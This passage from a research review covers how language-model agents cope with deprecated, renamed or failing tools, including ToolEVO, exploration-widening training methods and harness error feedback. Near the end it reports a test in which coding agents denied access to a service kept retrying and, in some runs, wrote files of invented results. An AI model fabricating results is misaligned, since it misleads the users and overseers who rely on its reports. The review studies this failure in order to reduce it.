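ToolEVO adds two features to the standard search. When a call fails, the search keeps the branch and has the model reflect on the error and propose corrections. When a replacement works, the model can call `UpdateTool`, which adds a description of the new tool to the prompt.

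Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on up to four of its own successful paths per question, 27,823 in total for Llama3-8B and 32,034 for Qwen2-7B. These paths can include an outdated call, the resulting error and the correction, which many fine-tuning sets leave out. They used the search only to collect these paths. During the test, the models wrote their most probable output at each step.

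The fixed-tool model is a good control because it learned from the same kind of search, run on the original tools. For Llama3-8B, it had 35,830 training examples, more than the model trained on changing tools. It also had the same prompt, which included `UpdateTool` and an instruction to use it after finding the replacement for a deprecated tool.

### How the models performed

The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, first for easy questions and then for hard ones:

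| Model | Original tools | Practised changes | Unseen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, no further training | 35.5 / 14.9 | 31.5 / 9.8 | 10.7 / 8.0 |
| Llama3-8B, fixed tools | 70.2 / 29.5 | 37.2 / 13.0 | 20.4 / 9.0 |
| Llama3-8B, ToolEVO | 66.7 / 30.3 | 66.2 / 28.9 | 61.6 / 28.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, no further training | 48.2 / 14.8 | 41.5 / 13.5 | 42.4 / 11.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, fixed tools | 68.8 / 30.8 | 40.8 / 17.3 | 47.8 / 16.9 |
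| Qwen2-7B, ToolEVO | 70.7 / 31.5 | 68.7 / 32.1 | 65.3 / 27.7 |

When the tools changed, ToolEVO's models consistently did better than the fixed-tool models, keeping most of their accuracy while the fixed-tool models lost between about 30 and 70 percent of theirs. Practising with different versions of the tools did little harm to their accuracy when the tools stayed the same.

The results are less clear about whether fixed-tool training does harm. In seven of the eight comparisons with changed tools, the fixed-tool model was still more accurate than the model without further training. It also had more accuracy to lose, so the size of its fall alone is a poor measure of harm. On easy questions with the unseen changes, the fixed-tool version of Llama3-8B kept 29 percent of its original accuracy, and the version without further training kept 30 percent. In the other three comparisons on easy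 questions, the fixed-tool model did lose a larger share. With the practised changes, for example, the fixed-tool version of Llama3-8B kept 53 percent, compared with 89 percent for the version without further training.

The unseen changes also seem to have been harder for Llama3-8B for reasons unrelated to practice. Without further training, the model had no practice with either changed version, yet it scored 10.7 percent with the unseen changes and 31.5 percent with the others. Qwen2-7B scored about the same with both.

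Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, lost little accuracy on easy questions when the tools changed, even without ToolEVO. Given the same outdated prompt, it scored 65.2 percent with the original tools, 63.5 percent with the changes practised in ToolEVO training and 60.2 percent with the unseen changes. Its accuracy on hard questions fell more, from 45.3 to 32.1 percent.

To see which parts of ToolEVO mattered, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested Llama3-8B with the unseen changes:

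| Version of ToolEVO | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 61.6% | 28.3% |
| Without `UpdateTool` | 55.4% | 21.9% |
| Without reflection on faulty calls | 41.7% | 15.5% |

In the version without reflection, the model still learned to respond to messages about deprecated tools, but not to the vaguer messages about other mistakes. It was still twice as accurate as the fixed-tool model on easy questions. On these questions, learning to follow a named replacement therefore seems to explain about half of the gain, and learning to correct mistakes from vaguer messages explains much of the rest.

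### The errors behind "extreme confidence"

Chen and colleagues sampled 50 failures from each of four models in the test with unseen changes and sorted them by cause:

| Model | Kept calling outdated tools | Called new tools incorrectly | Planning errors | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, fixed tools | 78% | 18% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama3-8B, ToolEVO | 2% | 30% | 68% | 0% |
| Llama3-70B | 6% | 68% | 16% | 10% |
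| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 36% | 32% | 26% |

The fixed-tool model's failures are clear evidence of tool persistence. In 39 of 50 sampled failures, the model kept calling tools that no longer worked, although the server was set up to return an error message naming each replacement. If the same share holds for the easy questions, the model failed in this way on about 62 percent of them, compared with less than 1 percent for ToolEVO.

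The sample does not include Llama3-8B without further training, so it cannot show how much fixed-tool training added to this persistence. The trained model could also have repeated the calls by copying them from its context, without any confidence in the old tools.

### Whether the habit comes from the prompt or from training

Both the fine-tuning data and the test prompts favoured the old tools. Later experiments separate these two causes.

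An outdated example in the context can be enough to make a model keep calling a tool the old way. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on a calendar, a task list and a mail client. The researchers had built these services themselves, so the models could not have learned them in training. An agent first completed one task, such as scheduling a meeting with a list of people in the `attendees` field. The researchers then renamed that field `guests` and showed the new name in the tool's schema.

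When the schema listed the current fields or values, agents that had successfully completed a task with the old version succeeded on only 49 percent of tasks. Agents succeeded on all tasks after one with the current version, and on at least 88 percent without any earlier task. Those with outdated experience mostly copied their own earlier call instead of checking the schema, and more earlier tasks made the problem worse. The services accepted the outdated calls without an error, so the results show how strongly agents copy a call that worked but don't show how they react to a failure.

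Training on fixed tools can also be enough to make a model worse at using changed ones. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on simulated household tasks, using 13 tools with names such as `Go` and `Take`. For the test, they merged these into five tools with new names, which the prompt described correctly. With only brief descriptions, the trained model completed 2.7 percent of tasks, compared with 13.5 percent for the same model without this training. Since the prompt matched the new tools, an outdated prompt cannot explain the result.

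In examples from a second training method, the trained model wrote `GoTo` or `GoToLocation`, which existed in neither version, rather than simply going back to the old calls. It had apparently learned a general way of writing calls that overrode the schema. Renaming the original 13 tools caused far less trouble than merging them.

The size of the drop also depended on the information available during training. With the second method, the model's success rate fell by 47.8 percentage points when it had trained and worked with brief descriptions. It fell by 17.3 points, from 86.9 to 69.6 percent, when the harness supplied detailed descriptions, a list of currently usable tools and the object the agent was carrying. A model that trains with detailed descriptions may learn to use them, although the extra information also made the tasks easier.

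Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, tested whether a model would still call a tool with a familiar name when the prompt ruled it out. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on successful runs with 12 tools that look up places in Beijing. At test time, they kept a tool's name but changed its description to rule out the old use, and offered a suitable tool under a new name. In tests with three different tools, the fine-tuned model called the forbidden one 8 to 23 percent of the time, compared with 2 to 8 percent without fine-tuning.

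This is some of the most direct evidence that practice with a name can outweigh a correct description. But the habit did not steadily strengthen with practice. For two of the three tools, the fine-tuned model called the forbidden tool less often after 800 training steps than after 200. In Blankenstein and colleagues' exposure experiment, too, most of the effect appeared early. All this evidence concerns exposure during fine-tuning or added training, not the much larger differences in frequency in pre-training.

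### Errors that name the replacement

A model in ToolQA-D does not have to discover a replacement for a deprecated tool, because the error message supplies it. Lv and colleagues compared such a message with one that reported only that the tool was unavailable, while another suitable tool remained in the list. They measured how quickly each model adapted:

adaptation score = e^−(n − 1)

Here n is the number of invalid attempts with the old tool. A model that switches after one attempt scores 1, a model that needs two scores 0.37, and a model that needs three scores 0.14. The table gives simple averages over tests with three different tools:

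| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Adaptation score, replacement named | Adaptation score, replacement not named | Accuracy, replacement named | Accuracy, replacement not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.90 | 0.57 | 23% | 22% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.08 | 57% | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.37 | 89% | 68% |

When given the replacement's name, the model trained with reinforcement learning had a nearly perfect score, which shows that it could follow an explicit instruction. It was much slower to find an alternative by itself. ToolEVO's success with deprecated tools may have the same limit, since Chen and colleagues did not test it without naming the replacement.

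Before supervised fine-tuning, the model usually followed a message that named a replacement, and afterwards it usually did not. The ToolQA-D results only suggest such a loss. The fine-tuned model still answered more questions correctly overall because it had become much better at the task itself. Similarly, in ToolQA-D, the fixed-tool models were fragile but usually still more accurate than the models without further training.

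A model can score low on adaptation and look overconfident even if it doesn't keep calling the old tool. In one example from Lv and colleagues, the fine-tuned model was told that a distance tool now required a different setting, but it continued as if the call had succeeded. They suggest that it had learned to treat every result as a sign of success because the calls in its training examples always worked.

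### How much exploration contributes

In ToolEVO's main comparison, both fine-tuned models learned from tree search, and only the tools differed. ToolEVO's advantage therefore comes from practice with changing tools, and it doesn't show that the exploration in tree search helped. To measure how much the search contributed, Chen and colleagues would have needed a third model that learned from ordinary attempts with the changed tools.

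Lv and colleagues obtained a similar benefit without search. They inserted unexpected results into successful runs, such as a message that a tool had been replaced, and followed each with the right correction. They also added examples with renamed tools and others in which the only suitable tool had failed permanently and the agent should stop. These altered runs made up 30 percent of the training data.

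After standard fine-tuning, the model was 45.3 percent less accurate when a message redirected it to another tool than when the tools were unchanged. Training on the altered data cut this loss to 5.3 percent. Training with only the inserted corrections cut it to 3.2 percent, so the model mainly needed examples of what to do after an unexpected result. But with the corrections alone, it stopped in only 1.7 percent of cases where no tool could help, compared with 99.6 percent when the training data also included examples of stopping.

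In the same study, a model trained with reinforcement learning followed named replacements almost perfectly, although its tools never changed during training. It had made its own mistakes and received basic error codes, while the supervised model had seen only successful runs. Changing tools may therefore be one of several ways to teach a model to respond to errors. Kim and colleagues found that reinforcement learning is not always enough, especially when the model must work out a new interface and the error only reports an invalid format.

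Outdated tools in ToolQA-D never start working again, so the test cannot show whether ToolEVO also makes models abandon tools that fail only briefly.

### Changing tools in newer tests

A literature search found no independent replication of ToolEVO, but tools continue to change and newer models still have trouble with the changes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the published versions of 515 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and removed another 22.1 percent.

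The team then used language models to make realistic changes to 123 servers and gave agents the updated descriptions. GPT-5.4's task performance fell by 13.7 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4 percent. Old habits may explain part of the drop, but the changes often added tools and parameters, which can make a task harder even for a model without those habits. Removing redundant tools or parameters had almost no effect.

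*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) replaced familiar tool names with random identifiers, such as `fn_x9`, and agents had to learn by trial and error what each tool did. In some episodes, the harness reassigned some identifiers between one task and the next, so a name the agent had just learned could now run a different tool.

Across 15 models, the average share of episodes completed fell from 32 to 23 percent when the identifiers changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate fell from 45 percent to zero, while Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode with or without the changes. Some agents kept testing assumptions that the results had already contradicted, which the team calls belief inertia. Frequent exposure to the identifiers in training cannot have caused this, because they were random and new in every episode.

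Claude Sonnet 5 also completed every episode when calls sometimes timed out at random but the identifiers stayed the same. When the team combined changing identifiers, random timeouts and strict limits on the number of steps, the model completed none. The limits alone had lowered its rate to 70 percent, so the drop to zero has no single clear cause. But the combination requires the agent to judge whether an error means that the tool has changed or that it should try the call again, which ToolQA-D does not test.

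## Training and data-collection methods that widen exploration

ToolEVO used tree search to give models practice with tools that change. Other teams have kept the tools fixed and tested ways to make a model try more of them, or try them more usefully. Many of these methods address the concern that training can strengthen whatever habits a model starts with.

### How a preference can feed itself

Suppose a model chooses a familiar weather service in 90 of 100 attempts and a new one in 10. Its calls succeed 60 percent of the time with the familiar service but 40 percent with the new one, because it has had less practice with that interface. If the developer fine-tunes the model to imitate only the successful attempts, 54 of the 58 training examples, or 93 percent, use the familiar service.

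If the model's choices then match that share and the success rates stay the same, each further round multiplies the familiar service's odds by 1.5, the ratio of the two success rates:

| Rounds of training | Familiar service's share of choices | Chance that 16 attempts include no call to the new service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 19% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 32% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 60% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 79% |

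With practice, the model's calls to the new service might succeed 80 percent of the time, but the model gets less practice with it in every round. This loop can happen without overconfidence, since the familiar service does work better for the model at this stage. If both services succeeded equally often from the start, their shares of calls would stay the same on average, although the model could still stop calling a rarely tried service by chance.

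### Tool-prior collapse and tool dropout

When this narrowing comes too early, it is the tool-prior collapse of *TimeClaw*, from May 2026. Liu and colleagues describe how evenly an agent spreads its calls with the entropy of its tool use:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Each p is one tool's share of the calls so far. With two tools, 10 calls to each give an entropy of 0.69, while 19 calls to one and 1 to the other give 0.20. A fall in entropy is a warning sign only while the agent is still exploring.

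TimeClaw makes its agent compare different solutions during a separate practice phase. For each practice task, the agent must produce at least two and check them against the known answer. If it already has notes from similar tasks, one solution must follow them and another must depart from them. In one task, the agent had to predict a share price for the next 33 hours and tried two forecasting tools. Chronos-2 predicted exactly 237 dollars for every hour and was off by 5.34 dollars on average, while TimesFM was off by 2.87. The agent noted that it should prefer TimesFM for similar price series. The system condenses such notes into rules and adds the relevant ones to the prompt in later tasks, without changing the model's weights.

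Two solutions are not much use for comparison if both rely on the same favourite tool. Liu and colleagues therefore use tool dropout, which hides some tools from the agent at random during practice. The probability of keeping tool i in the list is:

keep probability = ((1 + n_min) / (1 + nᵢ))^α

Here nᵢ is the number of times the agent has used the tool on this kind of task, n_min is the count for the least-used tool, and α sets the strength of the effect. If the agent has used one tool 19 times and another once, and α is 1, the frequently used tool has a 2/20, or 10 percent, chance of staying visible. If α is 0.5, the chance is 32 percent. The least-used tool and any tools the task requires always stay visible.

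The effect fades as the counts even out. Suppose an agent has two tools, makes one call per task, and always calls its favourite when that tool is visible. The favourite would get every call without dropout, but its share would settle at about 62 percent with dropout and α at 1, because the rule hides it more often as its lead grows.

The rule depends only on how often the agent has used each tool, so it hides an excellent tool as readily as a mediocre one. That is acceptable in practice tasks, where a poor answer costs little, and TimeClaw turns dropout off when the agent does real work. (Random choice among suitable tools, by contrast, applies when the agent is serving users.)

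Liu and colleagues tested how dropout affects tool use in four kinds of task. With dropout, the agent tried more of the available tools early on, and it made a smaller share of its calls to its five most-used tools.

The evidence that dropout improves results is weaker. The full system outperformed every comparison model, including GPT-5.4, on 27 of 30 measures in finance and weather tasks. In seven-day temperature forecasts, the mean squared error was 14.2 for GPT-5.4 alone, 13.1 for an agent with tools but no notes, and 10.7 for the full system. The notes therefore helped, at least on this measure, but the team did not compare them with notes from practice without dropout, so dropout's own contribution to accuracy is unknown.

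### Changing the habits a model starts with

Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness, because a model learns only from the actions it takes. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SynPlanResearch-R1*, using agents that answer questions from the web with two tools. One tool searches and returns short extracts with links, and the other reads a whole page. They observed that agents searched far more often than they read pages, and often answered after too few calls to either tool.

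They tried to correct these habits before reinforcement learning began, by fine-tuning on examples with longer and more varied tool use:

1. A program writes a random plan of three to eight calls. The first is always a search, and a coin flip decides between searching and reading for each of the others.
2. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, tries to answer the question while following the plan. Before each step, the program inserts a hint, such as a suggestion to examine one of the pages found, at the start of the model's written reasoning.
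3. The team keeps only runs with a correct answer and a valid format. Another model rewrites the reasoning so that the hints read naturally.

The hints were necessary because Qwen3-32B mostly ignored a plan that appeared only in the prompt. The table gives the average number of calls per question:

| Instructions to Qwen3-32B | Searches | Pages read | Runs that followed the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
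| Standard prompt | 1.35 | 0.05 | – |
| With a plan | 1.48 | 0.57 | 28% |
| With a plan and hints | 2.72 | 1.64 | 77% |

The model went from making 27 searches for each page it read to making fewer than two. The original imbalance may not have been entirely a bias, because an agent needs a search to find a page, and the search extracts sometimes contain the answer. Zeng and colleagues describe search as the more familiar tool, but they did not measure how often either tool appeared in training.

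The team then trained smaller models on these examples and continued with reinforcement learning. They compared these models with some that had ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning and others that went straight to reinforcement learning. Both comparison groups made more calls as training went on, but they still made fewer than the models that had started with varied examples, and they were less accurate. Reinforcement learning did not overcome their initial tendency to explore little within the 80 training steps compared. In bandit experiments, Schmied and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning widened exploration only modestly without an added bonus.

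At first, the models with the broader start received less reward than the ones with ordinary fine-tuning, and they overtook them only later. A developer who judged the method by its early results could have abandoned it too soon.

With Qwen3-8B, the full method averaged 0.580 on seven sets of questions, compared with 0.547 for the strongest earlier method. Zeng and colleagues tested the parts of the method on four groups of questions. Removing the hints lowered the score on three of them but raised it from 0.475 to 0.511 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so longer exploration doesn't help with every kind of question. Making the model's output less random during reinforcement learning hurt more. It lowered the score in all four groups, including a drop from 0.474 to 0.375 on WebWalkerQA, which requires moving through websites.

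These results show that early examples can change how much an agent explores. They are weaker evidence on whether the trained agents still preferred searching to reading, because the comparison between training methods counts all calls together.

In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) widened the training data by directing an agent to explore parts of existing software that it had not yet covered. They turned the outcomes it reached into new tasks and recorded fresh runs of these tasks. These runs, together with others in artificial environments, produced 30,395 successful examples. The tool lists in the examples contained 4,672 different names, but the agents called only 2,260 of them, so offering a model many tools is not enough to make it practise with them all.

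Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 85.1 on τ²-bench, a test with simulated customers, after fine-tuning on the resulting data, and 77.7 after fine-tuning on TOUCAN, the larger dataset described earlier. But the two datasets differ in many ways, including how thoroughly their makers checked the outcomes, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of exploration. Yuan and colleagues discarded failed runs during exploration, which leaves the model with fewer examples of how to recover from failure.

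### Rewarding tool use and keeping behaviour varied

A simpler way to make a model use a neglected tool is to reward it for doing so. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about photographs and can zoom in on part of an image. The questions are about where objects are in three dimensions, such as which of two objects a man is facing.

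The model already used the zoom tool in about 20 percent of its attempts. The team continued its training with reinforcement learning in five ways:

| Training | Attempts that use the tool, at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 2% | 59.2% |
| Same reward, tool banned throughout | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for correct answers that use the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy term | 3% | 62.9% |
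| Entropy term, tool banned throughout | 0% | 57.8% |

The bonus increased tool use fivefold but improved accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points over the ordinary reward. A bonus can increase the use of a tool even when the tool is unhelpful. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time without zooming and 58 percent with it. If a correct answer earns 1 point without zooming and 1.1 points with it, zooming has the higher expected reward (0.638 compared with 0.600) even though it makes the model less accurate.

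The entropy term instead rewards the model for keeping its options open as it writes. Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the whole attempt. The term's weight depends on the current average H:

weight = 0.03 × (0.9 − H) if H is below 0.9, and 0 otherwise

If H falls to 0.5, the weight is 0.012. The push towards variety grows as the model becomes more predictable and stops once its output is varied enough. The team first tried fixed weights, but low weights had no effect and high ones sometimes produced mixed languages or endless repetition.

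A model could raise its token entropy just by varying its wording, so Kim and colleagues also checked where it zoomed. For pairs of attempts at the same question, they divided the area shared by the two zoomed sections of the image by the total area the sections covered. This overlap averaged 0.55 with the ordinary reward, 0.56 with the bonus and 0.49 with the entropy term. The model with the bonus zoomed about three times as often as the one with the ordinary reward, but still in much the same places. In one photograph, the model with the ordinary reward zoomed in mainly on a man's upper body, while the model with the entropy term also zoomed in on the pram that the question was about.

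At the end of training, the model with the entropy term hardly used the tool, yet it was the most accurate. The team suggests that zooming early in training helped the model learn to read the whole image. The entropy term brought no improvement when the tool was banned, which supports this explanation. The size of the gain is less certain because the two results with the entropy term are peak accuracies during training, while the three without it come from the end of training or the point where accuracy levelled off.

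This study provides limited evidence about familiar tools because its main experiments offered only one tool. "Variety" in those experiments refers to image regions and written reasoning, not to a choice between tools. A smaller test on medical images offered several tools, including text recognition and object detection. Accuracy was 46.3 percent with the ordinary reward, 47.2 percent with a bonus and 48.8 percent with the entropy term. The team reported how often the model used any tool, but not how evenly it used the different tools.

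Training can also reward a model for choosing the tools a stronger model would choose. In *MENTOR*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models to solve mathematics problems with tools, using the solutions of a 235-billion-parameter model as a guide. The reward has three parts: one for a correct answer, one for using the same set of tools as the larger model in any order, and one for making no invalid calls.

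They also measured how closely the small models' choices matched the larger model's. In one comparison, the similarity score was 82.5 with a reward for correct answers only, 86.3 when the reward also required close matching of the larger model's calls, and 88.6 with the more flexible reward. The flexible reward also gave the best results on mathematics, general tool use and questions that require a search. Fine-tuning the small models on the larger model's solutions left their earlier tool habits largely in place. This partly conflicts with SynPlanResearch-R1, where fine-tuning examples did change later behaviour, although those examples were designed to be unusually varied.

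A high similarity score means that a small model has adopted the larger model's preferences, whether or not they are justified. If the larger model favours a well-known tool for no good reason, the small one will learn to do the same.

When Choi and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the small models increasingly avoided tools. The ordinary reward had the same effect on the visual agent. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, however, a reward for correct answers made a model call its code runner more often. The feedback loop described above could explain both outcomes, since such a reward reinforces whichever approach succeeds more often early in training. Tools may hinder a small model that often makes invalid calls but help a model that writes code well.

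### Directing the search among new tools

How much an agent should explore depends on how well it knows the tools. An agent that already knows how to search for a song gains nothing by trying five other functions first, and may run out of turns. With an unfamiliar shopping service, the same agent may need several attempts to learn what each function does and which arguments it accepts.

*ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this trade-off in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that agents operate through several hundred functions. No training task used the simulated versions of Amazon or Gmail. The test had 168 tasks that used only apps from training and 417 that also required Amazon or Gmail.

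The team compared two existing training methods. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, rewards whole attempts that succeed, including any wasteful calls along the way. MatchTIR also rewards individual calls that match a reference solution, which discourages detours. With Qwen3.5-9B, MatchTIR solved 75.6 percent of tasks with familiar apps, compared with 70.8 percent for GRPO. On tasks with unseen apps, it solved 58.3 percent, compared with 61.2 percent for GRPO, so training that discourages wasteful calls can also discourage useful ones.

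Fang's team then examined the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers a network computes as it processes text. After GRPO training, calls to the same app had similar representations even when the calls did different things. Searching for a product in one app and for a song in another had quite different representations. This could make it harder for the model to apply what it learned about searching in one app to searching in another.

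ToolCompass adds a second objective to training that groups calls by function. A language model first sorts the training tools into classes such as searching, sending and deleting. During training, the method takes the representation at the end of each call, converts it to a direction z, and compares it with a typical direction μ for each class. The probability that the call belongs to class k is:

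p(k) = exp(μₖ·z / 0.4) / (exp(μ₁·z / 0.4) + exp(μ₂·z / 0.4) + …)

The product μ·z is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose there are three classes, and a search call has a similarity of 0.6 to the search class and 0.2 to each of the other two. Its probability of belonging to the search class is 58 percent. If training moves the similarities to 0.9, 0 and 0, the probability rises to 83 percent. The training loss, −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class, falls from 0.55 to 0.19. Another term pushes different classes apart.

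With this objective added to GRPO, the share of AppWorld tasks solved rose for both models that the team tested:

| Model | Apps from training, GRPO | With ToolCompass | Unseen apps, GRPO | With ToolCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 58.3% | 70.6% | 56.8% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 78.2% | 61.2% | 70.0% |

The larger model gained 8.87 percentage points on unseen apps, reaching 70.02 percent. It beat LOOP, the best competing training method, by 2.9 points, and results varied by one to two points between training runs.

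Function labels alone do not account for the improvement. Training the 4B model to predict the same labels with an ordinary classifier raised its success on unseen apps only from 56.8 to 57.3 percent. The way ToolCompass arranges the representations seems to matter, although the experiments don't show exactly how this changes the model's choices.

The team also had a language model judge each call on the tasks with unseen apps. The table shows the average number per task for Qwen3.5-4B:

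| Calls per task | GRPO | ToolCompass |
|---|---|---|
| Directly needed for the task | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| Useful trials | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| Unproductive trials | 12.8 | 4.1 |
| All calls | 31.6 | 26.5 |

A call that returned an error counted as useful if it revealed something new. In one task, the agent had to buy earphones on Amazon and choose the cheaper way to have them gift-wrapped. The GRPO agent made 16 unproductive calls, such as checking unrelated orders and recommendations, and ran out of turns before paying. The ToolCompass agent made five unproductive calls and completed the order. The MatchTIR agent stopped after 15 calls without trying to pay.

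Besides success, Fang and colleagues measured a fall in wasted calls, not in the preference for familiar tools. The apps were "unseen" only in this stage of training. Pre-training data contain a lot of text about Amazon and Gmail, so the test does not show how the method would work with obscure services.

### What each method changes and costs

The methods intervene at different points:

| Study | What it changes | Main added cost | What it measured about tool choice |
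|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tools shown during practice | 300 practice tasks of each kind, with several solutions per task | Less concentration on favourite tools |
| Zeng and colleagues | Starting habits | 16 attempts per question by a larger model, then rewriting | Balance of tools in the collected examples; total calls after training |
| Kim and colleagues, bonus | Reward | Longer attempts, because every one uses the tool | Share of attempts that use a tool |
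| Kim and colleagues, entropy term | Training objective | Tuning, since a poorly chosen weight disrupts training | Variety of image regions and wording |
| Choi and colleagues | Reward | A larger model's solution to each training problem | Similarity to the larger model's choices |
| Fang and colleagues | Internal representations | Function labels for the training tools; under 1 percent more training time | Useful and unproductive calls |

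ToolCompass adds the least computing time to an existing training run, but it requires access to the model's weights. TimeClaw works with closed models because it stores what the agent learns as text. Its full practice run took about a day and many model calls, and both increase with the number of tasks.

Tool dropout is the only one of these methods tested for whether it reduces an agent's reliance on its favourite tools. In that test, the favourites were tools the agent had used often during practice, not tools that were common in its pre-training data. A rise in task success is a poor substitute for this measurement, because the most accurate model in the visual-agent results had almost stopped using its tool.

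The methods also differ in how they prepare an agent for failure. Tool dropout gives it practice at solving tasks without its usual tool, which could help if that tool broke. But a hidden tool returns no errors, so the agent gets no practice at deciding when to give up on a tool that is still listed. Agents in AppWorld do receive errors, usually because they called a working function with the wrong arguments. Correcting the call is then often better than switching tools.

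## Feedback given to the model after a failure

A harness can change what a model reads after a failed call by moving the error message, adding advice or listing other tools. None of these changes requires retraining the model. Experiments with them show what information helps a model retry, correct a call or stop using a failing tool at the right time.

### The same error in five forms

Woo and colleagues, who found that five of six models rarely repeated a call after a transient error, also tested what would make models do so. In November 2026 they reported on 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models received the same errors in up to five forms. Four of these added a sentence advising the model to repeat the call, correct the value that caused the problem, or stop and tell the user, depending on the error.

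| Form | Failed call and error | What the harness adds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | Kept | Nothing |
| Advice in the result | Kept | The advice, at the end of the error message |
| Replacement in the request | Removed | A note with the call, the error and the advice, at the end of the user's request |
| Note after the failure | Kept | The same note, in a new user message |
| Replacement in a new message | Removed | The same note, in a new user message |

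One experiment used 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools, such as flight and parcel lookups. The table shows how often six models took the right next step, which was to repeat the call after a transient error and to stop after a permanent one:

| Model | Transient, plain error | Transient, advice in the result | Transient, replacement in the request | Permanent, plain error | Permanent, replacement in the request |
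|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the plain error, the five models that seldom retried always stopped after a permanent failure. Llama-3.1-8B kept calling after both kinds of error, so its high score on transient errors doesn't show that it could tell the two kinds apart.

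Advice in the error message was enough for two of the Qwen models, while the others that needed help hardly responded to it. Moving the error into the user's request worked for all of them, even without advice. But without advice, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after only 30 percent of permanent errors and Qwen3-8B after 60 percent. Moving the error seems to have made these two models more likely to call again, whether or not a retry made sense.

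Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools even when the harness added "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when a new user message followed the failed call. It also stopped more often when more of its own failures were in its context, in 41 of 60 cases after two failures and 58 after three. Gumaan had found the opposite in two much smaller models, where each further failure made the same call more likely.

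The best form overall kept the failed call and added the note in a new message. On average, it beat the replacement in the request by 3.9 percentage points in the smaller models and 5.3 in the larger ones, nearly all because of the Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95 percent of permanent errors with the plain message, 2 percent with the replacement and 100 percent with the note after the failure.

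The team also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions. Qwen3.6-27B took the right next step in 57.8 percent of cases with the note after the failure, 45.6 percent with the replacement, and about 23 percent with the plain error. The note's advantage over the replacement was smaller for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and could be due to chance.

Woo and colleagues also calculated Gumaan's corrective gain, which is positive when the record of a failure makes the failed call less likely. It averaged +0.45 per token in the smaller models and +0.52 in the larger ones. It was negative in about 12 percent of cases, compared with at least 90 percent in Gumaan's smaller models.

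Copying may therefore be much weaker in larger models, but the tests also differed. Gumaan's failed calls contained deliberate mistakes, so they were improbable to begin with, while many of the calls in the newer test were correct and failed for other reasons. A positive gain is also undesirable after a transient error, because it makes the model less likely to repeat the call when it should.

### From the next step to the whole task

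To test complete tasks, Woo and colleagues built the note after the failure into the software that runs the model. The software had to recognise and classify errors by itself. The table shows the percentage of ToolMaze runs that passed:

| Fault | 7–8B models, plain error | 7–8B models, note | 32–70B models, plain error | 32–70B models, note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 60.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
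| Temporary | 2.7 | 28.3 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Permanent | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 62.0 |

The note raised the pass rate by 14.2 percentage points for the 7–8B models and by 10.5 for the 32–70B models, averaged over the two kinds of fault. Most of the smaller models' gain came from retrying after temporary faults. A run with a permanent fault passed if the agent reached the broken tool and then stopped, so the results don't show whether the note helped agents find a substitute.

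The software gave the right advice for 29.8 percent of ToolMaze's explicit errors. It gave none for 66.3 percent and misclassified the other 3.9 percent as temporary when they were permanent. In another version, the harness had access to the exact type of every fault and added the advice to the error message. Pass rates were 16.8 and 18.5 points higher than with the software's note, even though advice in the error message had usually worked less well. Identifying the fault correctly therefore seems to matter more than where the advice appears.

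The note made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, Kraishan's test. The score changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. The test scores the final state of a multi-step task, which one better decision may not change. The software also gave no advice about missing tools, because it classified those errors as ambiguous.

A small test with a coding agent showed that a model that doesn't stop can invent results. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the note, they made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. With the plain error, they made an average of 7.7 and 3.8 requests, respectively, and reported the problem in 67 and 50 percent of runs. They also wrote a file of invented results in 33 and 50 percent of runs.

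### Naming what else could work

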